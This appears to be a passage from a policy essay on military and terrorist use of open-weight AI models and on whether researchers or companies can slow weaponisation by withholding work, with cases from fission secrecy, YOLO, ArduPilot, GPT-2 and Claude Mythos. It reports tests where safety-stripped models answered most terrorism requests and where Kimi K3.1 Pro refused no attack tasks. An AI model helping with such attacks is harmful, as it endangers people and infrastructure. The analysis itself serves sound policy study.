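Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools in 2025. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computers run mainly on Huawei chips. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, are for AI hardware. A server that can run DeepSeek can also run other models, so a contract for servers is weak evidence of which software the buyer will use.

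CSET's contract data end in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and cover all kinds of AI. They show that the PLA had many suppliers ready to build on an open-weight model, but not how many did.

There is much less evidence of delivery. Haver judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek's models for intelligence, because a Chinese defence contractor claims to have supplied a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public sources. Haver also warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well their tools work. A contractor might exaggerate its list of customers for the same reason.

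Firmer evidence of everyday use comes from AVIC, a state aircraft maker. In 2025, a senior figure at its Shenyang design institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said the team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. This is a believable public statement by a user, but it concerns an office tool that a civilian engineer might use in much the same way.

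The example closest to a weapon is the P60, an autonomous military vehicle that the state-owned manufacturer Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It can carry out combat-support tasks at 50 kilometres per hour, and Norinco has linked it to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released R1 the month before, so if R1 was the model involved, it was probably a late addition to an existing vehicle. A large language model would be a strange choice for steering, though it might interpret spoken orders or plan routes. China treats the details of how such systems work as a state secret, and the unveiling does not show that troops have the P60.

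### Doubts within the PLA

PLA researchers are less confident about DeepSeek than the tenders suggest. Cheung and Lau call its adoption "nascent" and cite evaluations in which Chinese defence institutes found varying response times, results hard to reproduce under network stress, and samples too small for firm statistical conclusions. V3 sometimes proposed unstable or risky tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other analysts fear that an opponent could study the public parts of DeepSeek's system for weaknesses. Its advocates answer that the PLA could add verification, watermarks and tighter access controls.

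Similar doubts predate DeepSeek. According to Haver, researchers at the Academy of Military Science suggested in February 2024 that ChatGPT-like technology could greatly improve command systems, but warned that its weaknesses in intelligence work could have catastrophic consequences. Colleagues had recommended introducing generative AI gradually and checking how well it worked. Haver also points out a risk that a foreign army would not face. Chinese models have to conform to Communist Party ideology, and using an intelligence model that repeats the party's beliefs to analysts may be worse than using no model.

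Some of this caution may be routine, since military researchers everywhere add a paragraph on risks, and these warnings don't necessarily delay purchases. But the complaints about small samples and unstable results are specific enough to take seriously, and they help explain why the PLA might issue many small, short contracts before committing to a large one.

### What publication added for the PLA

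The Chinese developers' decision to publish their weights probably made less difference to the PLA than the tenders suggest. Because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (which also operates as Z.ai) are Chinese companies, the PLA could presumably have bought private copies or ordered special versions if the weights had not been published. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, which suggests that the PLA could approach a developer directly. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the PLA and Zhipu, and IANS notes that they did not report what the visitors discussed.

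Publishing model weights mainly changed who could build AI tools for the PLA. A small contractor can download Qwen, adapt it and offer a prototype within a few months without negotiating with Alibaba. The PLA can also compare models easily. It seems to have intended this in May 2026, when it asked for four model families to work on the same isolated network. An army that experiments through hundreds of small suppliers benefits a good deal from this, even if it could have obtained any single model another way.

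Open release can give a military access to foreign models that it could not buy. Meta, for example, would not have sold Llama to the PLA. Without Llama, however, the PLA's researchers could have used a Chinese model, perhaps with worse results or after some delay. Haver lists models from Tsinghua University and Zhipu among those that the PLA and its suppliers have very likely adapted.

A Chinese model can also be built on a foreign one. The "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory wanted to run in May 2025 is almost certainly the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on answers from R1. Anyone counting tenders would classify it as Chinese. The PLA may therefore have benefited from American releases mostly through the Chinese developers who built on them.

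### The United States and its allies

The US military's use of open-weight models is better documented than the PLA's in one respect, because the US Army's published account of its 2022 experiment is evidence of a working system on a real classified network. However, this was an experiment, not routine service. According to Schneier on Security, the Pentagon had deployed dozens of open-weight models by early 2026.

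The Pentagon needs open weights less than most armed forces do, because it can buy access to the best closed models. Its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed the disadvantage of relying on closed models. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open weights give governments more control, since no supplier can withdraw them or attach new conditions. The PLA's requests for models that work without internet access suggest that it also values independence from suppliers.

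Grogan's argument is reasonable, but it relies on the claim that open models have caught up with the frontier, and they are still some months behind. A government that relies on weights it holds gets secure access but somewhat weaker models, which could put it at a serious disadvantage in cyber operations.

The US government has also limited which models it can use. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban does not cover the Pentagon. The two House committees want the government to also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work. Under such a rule, a defence contractor would have to use weaker models, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

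Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee explains that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The committees want a standard that lets buyers identify the underlying model. Without one, the Pentagon could unknowingly run a Chinese model.

Among America's partners, Ukraine has made the most use of open models in combat. Its engineers have built open vision models and autopilot code into drones. Horowitz expected rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, Canada and much of Europe, to find military AI attractive because it lets them replace scarce soldiers with machines. Few of these countries have a leading AI developer. Open weights give the others models they would otherwise need a national programme or a foreign supplier to get, so an open release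 probably expands their options more than those of the United States or China.

### Armed groups

In theory, publishing model weights helps militias and terrorist groups the most, because they have the fewest other ways to get a capable model. Adoption-capacity theory doesn't clearly predict which of these groups would use one. Horowitz earlier applied the theory to suicide bombing and used a group's age to measure its flexibility, assuming that older organisations are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, replied that size was a better measure. The choice matters for AI because a small group that has existed for 30 years would count as rigid by age but flexible by size. Neither measure helps much with a single attacker using a laptop, who doesn't need to persuade anyone else to adopt the technology.

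By July 2026, terrorists had used AI for help in more than 30 known plots and attacks. These cases were linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 different AI tools. The figures don't separate downloaded models from online chatbots, so they provide hardly any evidence about the use of open-weight models. They also don't show how many of the attackers would have failed without AI.

In mid-2026 testers asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with various kinds of terrorism. Around a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave useful assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Two of the open-weight models had had their safety training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. The testers asked each question only once, so a persistent user could expect to get more help. But a useful answer doesn't necessarily lead to an attack, and terrorist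 groups have usually preferred cheap, familiar tools.

In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The targets were civilian, but a poorly defended military supplier might be just as vulnerable.

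Groups that want better drones have less reason to download a model, because most of the work comes after the download. A group without engineers would do better to get a finished guidance module and attach it to a drone.

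## Whether researchers can prevent weaponisation by holding back

Researchers have tried to keep their work out of weapons by leaving a field, keeping results secret or refusing to help military users. In the best-documented cases, this delayed military use at most. Nuclear physicists in the United States censored themselves almost completely in 1940, but the most important news was already public, and they were only trying to keep the bomb from Germany. In computer vision and drone software, other people carried on with what the original developers had made.

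### Leaving, withholding and refusing to help

Researchers who never do a piece of work produce nothing that others can misuse. This prevents a military use only if nobody else does the same work. Otherwise, it delays the use until another group does the work.

Researchers who don't publish their work keep it from outsiders until someone else rediscovers or steals it. In AI, they can also withhold code and weights, as OpenAI at first did with its language model GPT-2.

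Refusing to help military users is least effective once the work is public, because an army with competent engineers can read the code without the researcher's help. Refusing can still delay the army if it needs advice that only a few people can give. Otherwise, refusing gives the researcher a clear conscience and may contribute to a norm of refusing such requests.

### The odds that everyone stays silent

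If *n* groups can each make a discovery, and each independently stays silent about it with probability *p*, the discovery stays secret with probability *p*ⁿ. When each group is 90 per cent likely to stay silent, that probability is 81 per cent for two groups and about 35 per cent for ten. For ten groups to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret, each would have to be about 99 per cent likely to stay silent. The same formula applies to a decision not to do the research at all, since one willing group is enough to make the discovery.

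Under the formula, researchers have a better chance of delaying publication than of preventing it. If each group has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent for a year, the secret has a 12 per cent chance of lasting two years and a 4 per cent chance of lasting three, but the average wait until publication is still about 11 months. Commey applies the same arithmetic to substitutes.

Even if all researchers mean well, one of them may still publish something harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want what is best for everyone but decide independently whether to act. They show that someone will act more often than is optimal, because it takes only one agent who overestimates the value of acting. For example, suppose that publishing a result would do one unit of net harm, and that each group's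 estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single group has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. Among ten groups, the chance that at least one concludes this is 82 per cent.

If ten groups decide independently and each is 90 per cent likely to stay silent, the chance that the secret is kept is 35 per cent. If they all agree to follow one committee that is 90 per cent likely to choose silence, the chance rises to 90 per cent, provided that they keep their word. An agreement can also make silence easier to accept by assuring each group that its rivals won't take the credit. But coordination can fail all at once, because groups that stay silent only while the others do will all publish as soon as one does. Physicists saw coordination both succeed and fail within 15 months.

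### Fission research, 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would grow. Nobody yet knew of a nucleus that would behave this way. Szilard patented the idea in Britain and asked the government to keep the patent secret. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy says that Szilard used the patent mainly to try to interest the authorities, and that he failed.

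Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs what happened after Szilard heard in New York in January 1939 that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's team published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

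Physicists at Columbia had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then talked Fermi into asking the journal to delay publishing them. When the French note reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and that number would show whether a chain reaction was feasible.

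On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing. Meanwhile, the laboratories would share manuscripts privately with cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan. Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted that it would work.

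Joliot refused a week later. He believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years off. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia University. If others published first, the team might lose the credit, and with it funding for nuclear power research. An American press release had wrongly suggested that the main result was already published.

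On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and Columbia released its papers too. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April and started a secret project straight afterwards.

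Only Paris and Columbia were doing this experiment at the time, so just two groups had to agree and the plan looked likely to work. It failed because Joliot didn't trust the others to stay silent, which is how conditional agreements usually break down. Weart thinks the French would have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it, so a letter from either might have changed Joliot's mind. Even a successful pact might not have lasted. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

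The second attempt to withhold fission research went better. Once war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard held back a paper on reactor design in February 1940 and persuaded others to withhold theirs. The government declined to help, and an admiral told Szilard that the scientists could censor themselves if they wanted to.

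In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. Physicists no longer had to decide separately whether to withhold their work, and they lost less by waiting because the committee promised to publish their papers eventually with the original dates. Breit's task was also easier than that of AI researchers, because nearly every important American physics paper went through the *Physical Review*, whereas anyone can post a model or its code online.

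Physicists probably supported the scheme as much because of the war as because of its design. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. When he said this, France was collapsing, and secrecy served the physicists' own side. Researchers who want to keep AI from their own government's forces can't expect similar support.

### What secrecy kept from other countries

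Weart and Ord describe what happened to four of the main results:

| Result | What the discoverers did | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released per fission, spring 1939 | Published | Germany and Britain began official work |
| How little carbon absorbs neutrons, spring 1940 | Withheld | Soviet physicists published a similar finding in 1940 |
| Plutonium as a bomb material, May 1940 | Withheld | Germany worked it out in July 1940, Britain in early 1941; the Soviet Union learned of it through spies in 1943 |
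| Creation of neptunium, June 1940 | Published | Germany made it by May 1941; Soviet scientists noticed the paper about three years late |

Weart suggests that the plutonium paper, by Louis Turner at Princeton, could have given Germany an essential clue if published. If Ord's dates are right, secrecy delayed Germany by about two months at most, because its scientists had the idea themselves by July. The Soviet Union had to wait almost three years for the idea, but it might have overlooked Turner's paper, as it overlooked the one on neptunium.

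Withholding research can also alert rivals to its importance. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913") recounts how Flerov, then a Red Army lieutenant, found that articles on nuclear physics had vanished from foreign journals. He guessed that the West was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in 1942. Ord says the Soviets had drawn this conclusion by 1940.

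### The graphite secret

Weart's boldest claim is about carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is far easier to get than the alternative, heavy water. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed after George Pegram, Columbia's senior physicist, asked too.

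In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Germany and got a much higher figure. The German project turned to heavy water and never had enough. Weart concludes that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the absorption measurements in the German reports. Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns for the best German graphite, where lower is better, and attributed 7.5 of that to the carbon itself. A German colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was possible only if the moderator absorbed no more than 7.8. Using modern data, Park and colleagues get 7.7 for the same graphite, compared with 4.1 for the graphite in the first American reactor and 3.15 for pure carbon.

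So Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that German graphite was no use. It contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and can't be removed by heating. The Americans solved this mainly by finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, months before Fermi's measurement. It was short of every other kind of coke because steelmakers needed it.

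German scientists also identified the boron impurity without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle reported it in April 1941, and an army review in February 1942 acknowledged the contamination but described purer carbon as practically impossible to make.

Fermi's figure might still have helped Germany. At 3.0 millibarns, it matched Werner Heisenberg's prediction and could have led Bothe to suspect the graphite sooner, but it would not have supplied any coke. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises Katja Grace's study for the AI safety institute, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons. Park and colleagues' later findings strengthen the case that his efforts mattered little. The graphite secret is therefore poor evidence that withholding information can stop a weapon, because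 a shortage of materials could have stopped this one by itself. A small vision model for a drone, by contrast, needs no material as scarce as that coke.

### Redmon and YOLO

Joseph Redmon left computer vision because of a concern he had already raised in *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), which introduced his last object detector. Redmon and Farhadi end the jokey technical report by asking what people will do with detectors. They note that the military funds much vision research and has killed many people with new technology before. They hope most users are doing harmless things like counting zebras, but write that researchers have a responsibility to consider the harm their work might do and to look for ways to reduce it. The paper also links to the code, and a footnote discloses that the US Office of Naval Research and Google had funded the work.

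In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped computer vision research because its military applications and effects on privacy "became impossible to ignore". Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* describes the argument that prompted the announcement. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had just told authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that somebody should not submit because of those effects, and Redmon gave his own career as an example.

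About two months later, *YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) presented the next version. The new version scored 43.5 on a standard accuracy measure, up from 33.0 for YOLOv3, and ran about 12 per cent faster. It reused the part of Redmon's network that draws the boxes. Bochkovskiy and colleagues designed it so that anyone could train it on a single consumer graphics card, and they published their code. The series had reached version 10 by August 2024, according to *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), which still calls Redmon's version the most popular.

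Redmon's departure may have slowed the series a little, since two years separated the third and fourth versions. It isn't clear when Redmon stopped work, though, and other teams were publishing competing detectors throughout. Redmon could have withheld something valuable in 2015 or 2018, but by 2020 he could withhold only future improvements, which others could also make.

In tweets reported by Synced, Redmon also said that facial recognition would not exist if enough researchers thought about its risks. That may be true, but "enough" would have to mean nearly everyone able to build it.

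### ArduPilot and Operation Spiderweb

The developers of ArduPilot, the open-source drone autopilot, kept working on their software but refused to help weaponise it. Their code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018) commits them not to "knowingly support or facilitate" weaponisation. It forbids them to modify the code for weapons, or to design, test or use armed systems that run it, even when they aren't representing the project. The project can ban people who break these rules, but it can't ban users, because an open-source licence allows any use.

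On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in lorries. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that pilots outside Russia flew the drones over Russian mobile networks, which delayed both the video and the commands. The autopilot software ArduPilot, running alongside a cheap onboard computer with a webcam and a modem, kept each drone level and on course between commands. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) also reports that the drones relied on ArduPilot for navigation.

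Ukraine launched 117 drones, which CSIS estimates cost $600 to $1,000 each, and said it had hit more than 40 aircraft. US officials estimated that about 20 were hit, ten of which were destroyed. Vision models trained on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum probably helped the drone pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks, though nobody has publicly confirmed this.

In a post quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*, Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, wrote that the software was "launched from my basement 18 years ago". The developers already knew about its military uses. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the team called them regrettable, but wrote that the project could do little except refuse to support or advertise them. Another participant had always felt uneasy that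 ArduPilot could drop bags of flour on a target, because the same calculation can be used to drop a bomb. The developers could have kept this ordinary civilian function from armies only by removing it for everyone.

The pledge kept Ukraine from getting the maintainers' advice, but Ukraine evidently didn't need it. Withholding the code probably wouldn't have stopped the attack either. Ukraine reportedly planned the operation for more than 18 months, long enough to adapt another autopilot or write a simpler one. Free software probably saved its engineers time and money, but smuggling the drones across Russia was much harder than obtaining an autopilot.

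### What refusal can still achieve

Delay is useful if somebody uses the time, for instance to build the defences that Toner recommends. But secrecy delays everyone who relies on the published result. Joliot's paper alarmed German scientists and also prompted the British physicist George Thomson to warn his government and begin experiments. Wellerstein argues that the real impetus for the American bomb project came from a British report in 1941. Joliot's silence might therefore have slowed the Allies as much as Germany. Szilard would not have welcomed that, though someone who wants fewer weapons on all sides might.

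Refusal should matter more when the people who refuse are hard to replace. Ord thinks the Manhattan Project probably couldn't have finished its plutonium bomb in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The bomb needed explosives that crushed the plutonium evenly from all sides, and few people could work out how to do that. But the project also built a much simpler uranium bomb, and finished it within three days of the other. If all three experts had refused, the United States would still have had some bombs, though fewer. The leading AI companies may have employees who are as hard to replace. Refusal is unlikely to prevent the military use of drone vision, because a competent engineer with one graphics card can train a good detector.

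Refusals can also change what other people expect of researchers, and eventually the rules. In Wellerstein's account, Szilard's failed campaign led to censorship by the journals, then to a civilian system of government secrecy, and by 1943 to the army's control of the Manhattan Project. This is good evidence that a voluntary norm can become an institution. It is less encouraging about preventing weapons, since the institution helped the United States build one. After the war many scientists and even some officers wanted international control of the bomb, but the idea lost support as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Under the much milder NeurIPS requirement, authors must think about harm but can still publish.

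Some people object that refusal leaves the work to people with fewer scruples. In another ArduPilot thread, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, someone asked how the software copes with electronic warfare in Ukraine. Another participant pointed out that the developers' code of conduct forbids weaponising ArduPilot, and the questioner replied that the Russians would hardly struggle with the moral dilemma. Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, objected more gently to Redmon's departure. He thought Redmon could have stayed and used his reputation to raise awareness of misuse.

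The objection that scrupulous researchers should stay is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusal is pointless because somebody else will do the same work. If a replacement would produce the same thing, staying prevents nothing. Both can be true only if the replacement is as skilled but less careful, and care can affect the result. Care makes little difference in a public object detector, because the next user can retrain it for any target. It can make more difference inside a weapons programme, where an engineer can insist on testing the software against pictures of civilian cars before anyone puts it on a drone.

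## Companies that withhold models or refuse military customers

Companies can withhold more than individual scientists can, because they own the models and sign the contracts. But in the main cases since 2018, someone else built a comparable model or took over the work, sometimes within days and usually within a year or two. The delay seems to have been most useful in cyber operations, where defenders could use the time to find and fix flaws.

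A company can keep a model's weights closed to control who gets the model. It can separately refuse a military customer, or refuse only some of the uses that customer wants. Anthropic has kept Claude's weights closed but sold Claude to the Pentagon, while Meta published Llama's weights but banned military use of the model.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing risky research helps people who want to cause harm more than people trying to prevent it. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered the same knowledge anyway or heard it from other attackers, or if they can't understand the work or lack the money and skills to apply it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it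 themselves.

Each part of a release helps different groups. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, and weights help those that can't afford the training. By this reasoning, publishing weights most helps an army that has good engineers but no leading AI company in its country. A militia without engineers may not benefit from them.

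Defenders gain from publication if a good defence exists and is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Publishing nuclear research helps defenders even less, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe also mention drones, which are hard to defend against because they can approach many parts of a large site from many directions.

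They tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Among military uses, the case for publication looks strongest for models that find software flaws and weak for models that recognise targets. An army could test its camouflage against a published detector, but that benefit seems small compared with what an attacker gains.

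The framework leaves out the wider benefits of open science and the risk that spreading a technology makes war more likely. It is also hard to apply to armed forces, because the same army both attacks and defends.

Researchers often say that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to set this aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, which is the most debatable step in their argument. This is a sensible way to write a norm, but a company that wants to know what its own decision will achieve has to account for rivals, especially foreign ones that won't follow the norm.

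### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, and published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI released two more sizes in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime it studied the smaller models, gave four academic partners access for research and watched online forums for signs of misuse.

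Two master's students at Brown University recreated the largest GPT-2 model while OpenAI was still withholding it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had never worked on language models before. They adapted code from Grover, a similar public model, and had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data. Google provided the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000, and the copy did about as well as the original on most test datasets. The students published the weights partly to show that withholding them was futile and partly because such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

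In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had announced a plan to publish a copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless somebody offered a convincing reason not to. Leahy dropped the plan after talking to other researchers. The Brown students published their copy in August, so Leahy's decision delayed a public copy by about two months.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 probably prevented little harm, because few people were trying to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but no sign that those people had built anything. The researchers concede that monitoring forums can't reveal what state-backed groups are doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. A government that wanted the largest version could easily have paid the $50,000 needed to replicate it.

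Staged release also depends on keeping the model's weights secure. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman describes how Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey applies the waiting-time model described earlier to the people a withheld model could protect as well as to those it could arm. The model has three groups:

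- *sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies, which can steal, distil or develop a substitute
- *opportunists*, who misuse a model only if it is easy to get
- *defenders*, such as the many small teams that maintain software

A developer can keep the model closed, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it immediately with safeguards, or publish it immediately with almost no safeguards. Each policy's score is the benefit of wider access minus the harm from misuse. Open release carries an extra penalty because nobody can recall the weights.

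Suppose a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year and would gain capability *q* from the model. Compared with withholding, immediate release raises the group's expected capability after *t* years by

*q*e^(−λt)

With Commey's baseline figures, release adds 0.43 units for adversaries after one year (*q* = 1.10, λ = 0.95) and 0.47 for defenders (*q* = 0.95, λ = 0.70). Withholding therefore hurts defenders slightly more than adversaries, because defenders have fewer other ways to get the capability. Opportunists have hardly any other ways to get it, so they gain almost the full value of the model from release. If defenders could get the capability elsewhere faster than adversaries, the comparison could easily reverse.

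Giving defenders the model first protects them only if they put it to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy it at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversary's rate. At the baseline deployment rate of 2.5 per year, the best head start in the model, 1.72 years, succeeds 72 per cent of the time. A head start of two weeks, which is how long Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights, would succeed 9 per cent of the time.

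Under Commey's baseline assumptions, giving defenders a head start scored slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, followed by keeping the model closed permanently and then release with almost no safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, the head start in 31 per cent, permanent closure in 18 per cent and minimal safeguards in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. When Commey widened that range, permanent closure was best 32 per cent of the time. The inputs are also guesses, so the most one can conclude is that no policy is best in all circumstances.

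In the model, each group searches for a substitute independently, but a rival's open release gives them all one on the same day. If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model after *R* years, the average delay from withholding falls from 1/λ to (1 − e^(−λR))/λ. The table uses Commey's rates and assumes that a rival publishes after six months.

| Group | λ per year | Average delay if no rival publishes | Average delay if a rival publishes after six months |
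|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversary | 0.95 | 12.6 months | 4.8 months |
| Defender | 0.70 | 17.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Small group with no other route | 0 | Indefinite | 6 months |

The rival's release shrinks the time gap between adversaries and defenders from four and a half months to about nine days. Small groups also get the capability unless every developer able to build such a model withholds it.

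A company may also withhold a model to make money. Commey points out that closed access protects subscription revenue whether or not it improves security, so a company may restrict a model more than is good for society. It may also publish too freely, if an open model wins customers while misuse harms other people.

### Claude Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest recent case of a company withholding a model is Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public model, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. The head of Anthropic's testing team said that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of such flaws and write programs to exploit them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks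 and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend.

When Anthropic announced the model, OpenAI was already finishing a similar one, which it also planned to restrict to a small set of companies. For a few months, the leading developers withheld this capability from the public, though they had no formal agreement to do so.

In November, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level comparable to Claude Mythos 5, the version from June, according to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not succeed. Ten attempts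 are too few to rank the two models, and the networks had no human defenders. Neither model took over the hardest network, though OpenAI's newest closed models have since done so.

Substitution therefore took about five months, from June to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights, or about seven if the April preview was as capable as Mythos 5. In April, *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* treated the catch-up time as a test of whether open models were six to nine months behind. The result is near the short end of that range.

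A successful attack with the substitute, K3.1 Pro, cost about $42, and the model refused none of the testers' tasks. In June, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. By November, a foreign army could download a model with similar scores from a Chinese company.

The value of those five to seven months depends on what defenders did with them. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues against alarm, partly because people had predicted disaster from earlier open models too soon. In its view, a major unknown is how much important software people can repair during months of private access. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, but attackers can still exploit a flaw until somebody has written a fix and users have installed it.

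### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the best-known refusal of a military customer. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to end its involvement, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract, which ran until March 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms, but allowed other military work such as cybersecurity and training.

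The Pentagon replaced Google, and by the end of 2019 much of the work had reportedly gone to Palantir, a data-analysis company that has long worked for the military. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help commanders find targets. A year later, the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

It is unclear how much time the Pentagon lost when Google left the project. Google gave about nine months' notice and finished its contract, so the work may have continued without a break. But Google had some of the world's best computer-vision researchers, and its replacement may have been worse for a while. Google's own loss is clearer, because a competitor built a large business on the project.

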